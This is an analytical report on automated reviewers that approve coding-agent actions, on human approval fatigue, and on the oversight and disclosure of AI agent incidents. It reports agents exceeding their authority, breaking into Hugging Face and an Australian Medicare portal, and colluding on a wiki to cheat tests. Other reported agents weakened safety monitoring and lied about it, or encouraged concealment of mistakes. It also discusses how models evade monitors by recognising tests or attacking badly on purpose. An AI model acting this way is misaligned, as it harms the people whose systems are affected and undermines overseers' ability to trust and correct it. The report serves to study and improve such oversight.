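A coding agent calls tools to read or edit files, fetch web pages, or run shell commands. A shell command is a line of text that can make the computer do anything from listing a folder to deleting a database. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user must approve most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. According to *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026), fixing one failing test in Kiro could take three approvals: one to run the tests, one to edit the code and one to run the tests again.

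Codex asks for the user's approval less often because it runs the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that only actions outside these limits need the user's permission. Many of these actions are mundane, such as connecting to a website.

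The prompts exist because agents sometimes do more than the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live production database. Anthropic calls this behaviour "overeager" because the agent was trying to help but did things the user had not intended.

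### How the automated reviewers work

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents the feature as a "middle path" between frequent prompts and no checks at all. Auto mode sorts the agent's actions into three tiers. Reading and searching files needs no review. Most edits inside the project folder also skip review because developers can inspect and reverse them later with version control. Almost everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

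The reviewer works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, the model processes the same information again, reasoning step by step before deciding. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%, which Anthropic accepted in return for far fewer needless interruptions.

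Anthropic gives the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's explanations, which might persuade the reviewer that a bad action was justified, and the tool results, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text. But the reviewer then lacks facts it may need. For example, if the agent cancels job 123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or made it up.

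Codex's reviewer receives more information. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer gets the relevant tool results as well as the conversation and can make its own read-only checks, but it does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It reviews only requests to leave the sandbox, so most actions never reach it.

| | Claude Code: auto mode | Codex: Auto-review | Kiro: Approve for me |
|---|---|---|---|
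| Runs without review | Reading files, and most edits inside the project | Whatever the sandbox allows | Actions that existing rules allow |
| Goes to the reviewer | Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | Actions that no rule covers |
| Blocked | Sending code or secrets outside; many destructive actions, unless the user clearly asked for them | Leaking private data, searching for credentials, seriously weakening security, irreversible destruction | Actions that a rule forbids or the reviewer judges unsafe |
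| Control returns to the user | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | When the reviewer is unsure, or after 3 blocked steps in a row |

Most of auto mode's blocks depend on what the user has said. The September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* has a long list of actions that the reviewer blocks by default, including deploying software to production, deleting cloud storage in bulk and disabling a test that guards a security feature. A clear instruction from the user can permit many of these, but a vague one cannot. For instance, "Clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion.

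A few refusals are stricter. Anthropic's reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. This resembles ORR's rule for train doors, which neither the automation nor a person may override, but it is weaker because the user can switch out of auto mode or run the command personally. Kiro also has safety rules that users cannot change, and it applies the stricter rule when two conflict.

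After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to finish the task. This prevents one mistaken block from ending hours of work, but it also gives a badly behaved agent another chance. If the reviewer had an 11% chance of missing each dangerous action, an agent that attempted three would get at least one through about 30% of the time. OpenAI tells the agent not to pursue the same result by a workaround, and all three products limit the number of consecutive blocks. If no user is present to take over, Claude Code ends the session.

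Automated reviewers greatly reduce the number of interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by OpenAI's own agents. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review, and the other 720 would previously have interrupted the user. Auto-review approved 713 of these and denied seven. The agents found another way to proceed in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. In Amazon's internal trial of Kiro, about 30% of actions went to the reviewer, which referred 2% of those to the user, or roughly 60 in every 10,000 actions overall.

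### Approval fatigue

All three companies justify the change by citing approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts tend to stop paying attention to what they approve. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, give the same reason for the automated reviewer in Cursor, another coding tool. The usual evidence is the approval rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Amazon found a rate of 97.1% in Kiro's command-line version.

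These rates don't prove that users are careless. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who judged every prompt correctly would approve 99.9% of them. A stronger sign is that many users have arranged not to see the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules allowing some shell commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. For instance, a rule that permits every command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python program. Auto mode sets such rules aside so that the reviewer can check those commands.

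Users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for a whole task, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people exercise judgement when the question is worth their time. However, a user may reject a plan because it is inefficient or based on a misunderstanding of the task, so the 39% does not measure how well people detect danger.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

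To measure that directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that it was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything harmful.

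The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) when Anthropic gave it the same commands. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
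| Human blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Human approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The miss rate was therefore 86% for the testers and 11% for auto mode. With 1,053 paired results, a difference that large cannot be due to chance.

The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check. Requiring approval from both a tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, instead of six. The testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands, and the same kind of overlap limits the benefit of using two sensors on a train.

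Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor performance. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, whereas auto mode's rate did not change. But if the testers had blocked 17% throughout, they would still have caught only about 179 commands instead of 143, so showing them fewer prompts would not have been enough to make them reliable. The decline also may not be entirely due to fatigue, because unless the vendor randomized the timing of the dangerous commands, testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

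Anthropic leaves out some details that affect how informative the 89% figure is, most importantly the number of different commands. If the vendor had shown each of 20 commands to about 50 people, the human result would still come from 1,053 decisions, but auto mode's result would mostly reflect its response to 20 commands.

The experiment also didn't measure false alarms, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode clearly doesn't block everything, since it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's earlier test, but that test used a different version on different work. A full comparison would report both kinds of error for the same version.

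### Real sessions and outside attacks

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. In May and June 2026, it had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. The model scored how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant harm at the level of deleting rows from a production database. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did something at least that harmful without the user's explicit request, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level tested.

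This is valuable evidence because the users had real work at stake. But the percentages cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report what share of manual or auto mode sessions was flagged. If the safety systems flagged one manual session in 1,000 and three auto mode sessions in 1,000, perhaps because auto mode sessions are longer, serious unintended harm would occur in 63 of every million manual sessions and 72 of every million auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then have the higher rate of harm. If they flagged manual sessions more often, auto mode's advantage would be larger than it appears.

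The two groups may also have been doing different work. Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive tasks, and if users follow that advice, manual sessions would look more dangerous. A fair trial would assign similar tasks to each mode at random.

Two outside organisations tested auto mode against attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the user's environment. On a separate set that Anthropic never received, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The separate set matters because a developer can easily make a reviewer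 catch known attacks without making it better at recognising others.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, whereas 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model using Auto-review. With permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models. That left almost no attacks for the reviewer to stop, so the test does not show that auto mode was responsible for Claude's result.

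In OpenAI's published tests, Auto-review missed 9.7% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour. Trębacz and colleagues did not compare it with people. They warn against relying on it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

### Why AmPermBench found a much higher miss rate

A test designed around ambiguous instructions produced a far worse result. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine maintenance of software systems. The agent had to delete old branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or remove stored files. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job" for a certain ticket when jobs with similar names belonged to other people. For each request, fixed rules defined what the agent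 was allowed to act on.

Agents attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of these through (81%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions.

The paper gives two main explanations for the gap between this and Anthropic's 17%. One is that many of the actions never reached the reviewer. The agents made 93 of the 253 changes by editing files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review, and 51 of these were unauthorised. The exemption makes sense for source code because developers can inspect the edits later. But in AmPermBench the project folder also held the records that controlled jobs and stored files, so an ordinary edit could have the same effect as a dangerous command.

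This explains only part of the gap, because the reviewer still missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions it checked, or 70%. The other explanation is that Anthropic took its 52 cases from employees' ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side in their tasks. They say the two results come from different workloads and do not contradict each other.

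| What the reviewer had to catch | Reviewer | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | Auto mode, at launch | 5.7% |
| Apollo's attacks, after Anthropic's corrections | Auto mode | 7% |
| Synthetic overeager actions | Auto-review | 9.7% |
| Commands planted in the testers' sessions | Auto mode | 11% |
| Real overeager actions at Anthropic | Auto mode, at launch | 17% |
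| AmPermBench, actions that reached the reviewer | Auto mode, April 2026 | 70% |
| AmPermBench, all actions | Auto mode, April 2026 | 81% |

The reviewer does well when a command looks dangerous in itself, but badly when the danger depends on who owns something. Anthropic had already noticed this weakness. In most of the misses it examined from its 52 cases, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. Almost all of AmPermBench's questions are about consent.

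The 81% is therefore a poor estimate for everyday use. One type of task, removing stored files, accounts for 78 of the 115 misses, and without it the miss rate would be 64%. Ji and colleagues tested one model on simulated systems in April, and Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information. But such cases would matter even if they were uncommon. If they made up one in ten dangerous actions, and the reviewer missed 81% of them and 11% of the others, it would miss 18% overall.

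AmPermBench had no human reviewers, so it cannot show whether users would have done better. Users may have their greatest advantage over an automated reviewer here, since people generally know which jobs are theirs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found gaps in *Shall We Approve?*. Auto mode, with a substitute model as the reviewer, led to harm in 14.8% of tasks, compared with 19.7% with no approval at all.

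### How often agents exceed their authority

The benefit of any reviewer depends on how often the agent attempts something it shouldn't. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in October without a reviewer. They developed 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The tasks covered software, office work, travel, finance and other areas. In one, the user asked the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent also used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

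Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and surrounding software. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference. Since the tasks came from known failures, 19.2% is not the rate to expect in ordinary work. The test could also understate the problem, because Zhang and colleagues counted only violations they had defined in advance.

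More than a third of the violations happened in tasks where the forbidden action caused no direct safety or privacy harm. A reviewer that checks mainly for danger would probably allow many of these actions, even though the user never agreed to them. A careful user could refuse them simply because they didn't want them.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. Consultation could plausibly have prevented some violations, since the simulated user refused proposals that went too far and the association held after adjusting for model and type of task. The comparison does not prove this, because agents may ask more often in tasks where the limits are clearer.

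This raises a concern about auto mode, which encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. Reviewing an action and answering a question are different tasks, and a user who no longer has to approve routine commands could give more attention to the few questions that matter. But if the agent also asks fewer questions, the user loses chances to correct it both when approving commands and when answering questions.

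### A weak human baseline

Anthropic's results are strong evidence that auto mode is safer than people approving prompts without much thought. Whether users should stop approving actions also depends on who those people were, what the automated reviewer missed and who interpreted the evidence.

The testers had little reason to protect the code, because it wasn't theirs, no customer depended on it, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably check more carefully. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Real users also often switch off the checks, which suggests that having something at stake does not make people read every prompt. The true human miss rate may well be below 86%, but it would have to be one-eighth of that to match auto mode's.

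The larger problem is that an inattentive human is an easy standard to beat. If a rule requires only that a new system be at least as good as the old one, as the French test for metros does, a mediocre automated reviewer would pass because the users it replaced were worse. Utah has a similar problem if doctors hardly look at the prescription renewals they sign.

Whether auto mode is safer than user approval depends on how carefully the user reviews commands. Out of 1,000 dangerous commands like those in the experiment, the testers would let through about 864 and auto mode about 110. A careful reviewer who caught 95% would let through 50, so replacing that person with auto mode would more than double that number. In its account of how it built auto mode, Anthropic acknowledged that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves each action carefully.

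Anthropic can reply that hardly anyone reviews hundreds of commands a day that carefully, so the realistic choice is between an automated reviewer and a tired person. That is persuasive for routine work. But prompts for so many trivial actions caused some of the inattention, so the automated reviewer could also be compared with a system that makes better use of the user. Kiro, for example, refers only the cases its reviewer finds uncertain to the user. Giri and Raina do not report how often users decide those cases correctly. The experiment gives some reason for pessimism, since even testers early in their sessions missed most of the dangerous commands.

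Severity could also change the result. The experiment counts every dangerous command equally, but deleting a customer database is far worse than deleting a folder that somebody can restore. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The testers would have been the safer reviewers overall only if those six were, on average, more than 133 times as harmful as the 800. That seems unlikely if the commands were of similar severity, but more plausible if a few could have destroyed a business. Anthropic has not broken the results down by severity. The most serious harms in the flagged sessions were also less common in auto mode, which provides some reassurance.

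Auto mode could also lead agents to do more work. Anthropic says that among companies on its Team and Enterprise plans, users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. More work brings more opportunities for mistakes, but the testers missed dangerous actions at almost eight times auto mode's rate. Agents in auto mode would therefore have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous actions before more got through than with reviewers like the testers.

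Anthropic planned the study and decided that the evidence was good enough to make auto mode the default. It also sells the product and benefits commercially when agents can work longer without stopping. An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions and two other organisations carried out the attacks, all on Anthropic's behalf. No independent safety assessor had to accept the argument first, as one would have for a French metro. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that automated review is better than constant prompts, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asked for more independent confirmation (Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). However, Anthropic has published unflattering figures, including the 17% miss rate, and outsiders such as Ji and colleagues can test the product themselves.

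Anthropic began making auto mode the default on 14 August for its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers kept manual approval at first so that their administrators could review the change. According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan.

Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even though people in its experiment missed 86% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense if users take the time to understand a few important changes and leave routine commands to the automated reviewer. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that users do engage with decisions of that kind. But the experiment measured how people respond to a single line of text in the middle of other work, so it does not show how many dangerous production changes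 a careful reviewer would catch.

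## Who approves and investigates AI agents that act without sign-off

Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon each decided for themselves that an automated reviewer could take over most of the user's approvals. Before RATP could remove its drivers, an assessor had to examine the system and the state had to authorise it. Outside bodies can also investigate railway accidents, and a regulator can stop the trains. By December 2026, developers of AI agents faced some of these requirements in the European Union and mostly voluntary versions of them in the United States.

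### Approval and audit

None of the main American or European rules requires a developer to get permission before letting a coding agent act without the user's approval. The table lists the rules that come closest to requiring this.

| Rule | What it asks for | Binding? | Does it cover a coding agent's approval prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | No | Only if the company counts the prompts or the automated reviewer among its controls |
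| US executive order, June 2026 | Federal review of the most advanced models for up to a month before release | No | No, it concerns national security risks |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems that people can effectively oversee | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Only if the agent counts as a high-risk system |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most capable models | Yes, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 | Indirectly, as one possible way to reduce a model's risks |

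President Trump signed the Accord on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. It has four layers, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A company must run internal controls on its models, partly to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports. The Accord is only "morally binding", so a company would not break the law by ignoring it. Amazon did not sign, so the Accord does not cover Kiro.

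The companies have since agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired in December could start before the company has any standards to check against. The company will also write those standards itself, whereas a French assessor works from a decree that the metro operator cannot change.

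Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules about who may audit could bring it business, but the question is a good one. French metro projects can choose only approved or accredited assessors, while the Accord does not appear to restrict the choice in this way.

The June executive order comes closer to prior approval because federal officials examine a model before the public can use it, although Newsday (2026) reports that developers take part voluntarily. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies complained in their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the framework for these reviews was confidential. Outsiders therefore could not tell what a model had to do to pass, or whether it could fail.

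Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the designers of a high-risk system to make sure that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and must be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each action, so a system with a stop button and an attentive supervisor could comply.

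Article 14 is unlikely to cover a programmer's coding agent. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure, but not ordinary software development. Article 14 might cover an agent that managed safety functions in an electricity network. The EU has postponed the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Even then, providers will assess their own compliance for most of the listed uses, so those uses will not need anything like a prefect's authorisation.

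Neither Article 14 nor the rest of the Act sets a maximum rate at which human overseers may miss dangerous actions. Anthropic's testers could refuse each dangerous command but approved 86% of them. A provider could argue that approval prompts satisfy Article 14 because the user can always refuse, and a regulator could reply that oversight that fails so often is not effective.

 

The Act's rules for general-purpose models currently have more force. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives it a power to stop operation, like the one California used to take Waymo off its freeways. But the rules address risks from the model, not features of the product built around it, such as approval prompts. The Commission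 could ask a provider to reduce a risk, and the provider might do so by restoring prompts, strengthening its automated reviewer or limiting what the agent can reach.

Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), the code requires signatories to make the board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance that risk management is adequate. Internal auditors, who would still be the company's own employees, could examine access controls, logging and monitoring, which are some of the safeguards a company relies on when nobody approves an agent's actions.

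### Incidents that OpenAI found late

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI evaluation, the company's agents broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the break-in that month, but not that other agents had spent about two months using a little-used German programming wiki as a message board, where they shared ways to cheat on their tests. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by the agents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it.

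OpenAI then published a framework for disclosing misalignment, its term for agents pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. The framework is voluntary, as Forlini (2026) explains in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, so OpenAI can still withhold a case. The first six reports included agents that invented data and others that left notes encouraging later runs to conceal mistakes.

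By 16 October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. An automated grader, an AI model that scores another model's work, did not consistently treat this as a problem. In the most recent incident, a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

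Most of these agents were in training or under test, so no user was there to approve their actions. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's coding agent misbehaves, but better evidence about the monitoring that has to replace a user's approval. In most of the cases, that monitoring did not alert anyone in time to intervene.

OpenAI says it has since strengthened its security, improved its grading and blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. It says it also now monitors all traffic from evaluation and reinforcement learning (training by reward), which implies that some of this traffic had gone unmonitored. Blocking internet access, like fencing a railway, limits the damage even if nobody notices what the agent is doing.

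The 19 cases cannot show how often such events happen, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and a single case can cover many events. In one case, the same set of notes appeared 27 times.

On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. Yokohama's operator did not resume unattended running until engineers could explain why the train had reversed. Metrorail keeps train protection separate from automatic driving, a separation that is missing when an agent can change its own monitoring.

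### The Medicare breach

One of OpenAI's agents also got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards for public use, and it retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

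| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident after reviewing old runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

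OpenAI sent its email to an address for security tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email, a delay for which the government was partly responsible.

A legal deadline for reporting could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, and a designated contact might have saved a few more days. Only better monitoring could have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently did not know that it had anything to report.

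OpenAI found the breach through its own review, and Services Australia investigated the vulnerability. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered a forensic investigation, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). The government also set up a taskforce and a rapid review. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new internal measures, as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

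The public got almost 100 pages of emails and text messages because a senator asked for them. They show clearly who told whom about the breach, but correspondence between officials cannot explain why the agent broke in or why OpenAI's monitoring missed it. The breach has strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation, which it may introduce in 2027.

### Investigators who need the company's permission

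After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. OpenAI and the outside groups published their reports on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI set the terms of the review, whereas Japan's safety board did not need the Yokohama operator's permission to investigate why 63 design meetings had missed a fault. Nolan reports that the OpenAI review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of the company's own systems, which continued after that week. The investigators had only a few days at OpenAI's offices. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argued that groups like METR have to consider whether they will lose future access if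 their scrutiny is tough. An outside review on these terms is still better than none, since the investigators saw evidence that nobody else outside the company could see.

Investigators also need records, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and provide them on request. Agents should be easier to investigate than trains in this respect, because a log can preserve every command and often the model's written reasoning. But the developer holds the log and decides who may read it.

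European law requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, or two days for the most severe, according to Nolan. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent a report about the German wiki but would not say when it had arrived. The Next Web notes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that such reports go to the authorities, not the public. The wiki episode does not fit neatly into any of the legal categories because it caused no measurable harm. The Yokohama collision was similarly hard to classify, but Japan's safety board had a rule for exceptional accidents.

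The United States had no law requiring OpenAI to disclose these events. Outsiders have tried to compile a public record. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes about its models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared two more anonymously. Such a collection mostly reflects which developers publish their failures, so using it to compare companies would penalise the most open ones.

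### Safety cases for AI agents

A developer could also set out its evidence in a safety case before removing human approval. So far, researchers have mostly published outlines of what such a document might contain. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body with no power to approve or block a product, has helped write several.

The simplest argument is that a model is not capable enough to do serious harm. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply it to cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. The developer lists the ways somebody could use the model to cause unacceptable damage, chooses test tasks that represent each one, and shows that the model cannot do them. This argument was reasonable for weak models, but it is hard to make for agents like those that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal.

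Korbak, Clymer and colleagues (2025), in *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, instead assume that the agent might try to do harm and argue that its controls would stop it. Their example is a hypothetical agent working inside an AI company, which must not leak sensitive information. A red team, whose job is to play the attacker, prepares models that deliberately try to leak data in a copy of the working environment. The developer then has to defend three claims:

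- The red team got the models to attack about as well as they can.
- The controls work at least as well in real use as they did in the test.
- The estimate of the risk in real use, based on the test results, is a cautious one.

This outline is the closest to what a coding agent's developer would need, because an automated reviewer is this kind of control. Apollo's attacks on auto mode are partial evidence for such a case. But Korbak and colleagues set out to support claims that a control would stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, and OpenAI's researchers do not claim this for Auto-review.

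Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) comes closer to a full safety case. In it, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of taking harmful actions on its own that contributed to a catastrophe. METR reviewed the argument. The conclusion doesn't cover lesser harms, such as a coding agent deleting a company's database. None of the three companies appears to have published a full safety case for replacing the user's approval with an automated reviewer.

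### Whether a safety case can work for a model

A safety case has to show that a product meets its specification, but nobody has fully specified what a coding agent should do. "Clean up my branches", for example, means different things in different projects.

Developers can reply that a safety case needs a specification only for what it claims. "The agent cannot reach the production database" is exact enough for a conventional program to enforce, while "the agent never does anything the user would object to" is too vague. Codex's sandbox works this way, and Peleska and colleagues used a similar approach when they kept AI out of a train's braking decisions. The reply holds for actions that a sandbox blocks, but not for requests to go beyond the sandbox, which the automated reviewer has to judge.

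Frequent changes are a more practical problem. A company may replace the model, the reviewer's instructions or the agent's tools within months, and evidence about the old combination may not apply to the new one. An AI developer could sort changes by their effect on safety, as French metro operators do, but the sorting would be harder. A metro engineer can usually trace which functions a change affects, whereas retraining a model can alter its behaviour in ways nobody intended. The developer would probably have to rerun the red team's attacks for every new model, although automated tests make this much cheaper than sending trains out at night.

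The most serious objection is that a model may detect a test and behave better than it would in real use. In work with Apollo Research, OpenAI found that its models took fewer covert actions when they detected that they were being evaluated. Railway engineers never had to allow for this, because a train cannot detect a test.

A calculation shows the effect on the evidence. Suppose an agent recognises a share s of its tests and always behaves well in those. If it completes n tests without a dangerous action, only the other (1 − s)n tests are informative, and the upper limit on its true rate, with 95% confidence, is

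3/((1 − s)n).

If an agent passes 3,000 tests without recognising any of them as tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.1%. If it recognises 90% of them, the limit rises to 1%. If it recognises all of them, the clean results provide no evidence, however many there are. The developer usually doesn't know what share of the tests the agent recognises.

Control arguments partly avoid this problem because the red team tells or trains the model to attack. The result depends on whether the controls catch the attack, and much less on whether the model would have chosen to attack. However, a model could deliberately attack badly during testing in order to escape detection later, which is why the first of Korbak and colleagues' claims is so important. People can also write attacks themselves to check whether the model is holding back.

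Another defence is to read the model's reasoning, because a model that recognises a test may write that down. OpenAI's results depended on reading and trusting this reasoning. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* called the field "unprepared" for models that recognise tests and have opaque reasoning, and urged developers to keep reasoning transparent. According to Nolan, OpenAI later found that its Astra model's reasoning revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour than its predecessor's had. That release would have weakened a safety case that relied on readable reasoning, even if the new model behaved no worse.

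### The case against prior approval

Examining a substantial change to a French metro usually takes five months. If a regulator had spent that long examining auto mode from its launch, it would have finished at about the time Anthropic made auto mode the default. By then Anthropic had strengthened the reviewer, so the regulator would have approved an outdated version. Requiring approval for each improvement might also have discouraged Anthropic from making improvements.

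Delay also does harm when the human check is poor. Suppose a regulator takes five months to examine an automated reviewer that misses 11% of dangerous commands, while users keep missing 86%, as Anthropic's testers did. If there are 100 dangerous commands a month, 75 more get through each month than if the reviewer had been working, or 375 over the five months.

Now suppose the examination would have exposed a reviewer so bad that it blocked nothing, and that without the examination nobody would have noticed for a year. Keeping the users in place would then stop 14 commands a month, or 168 in total. If p is the chance that the reviewer is this bad, the examination prevents more than it costs only when

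168p > 375(1 − p),

which means that p must be above about 69%. No sensible developer would release a reviewer with odds like that, so on these numbers prior approval does more harm than good.

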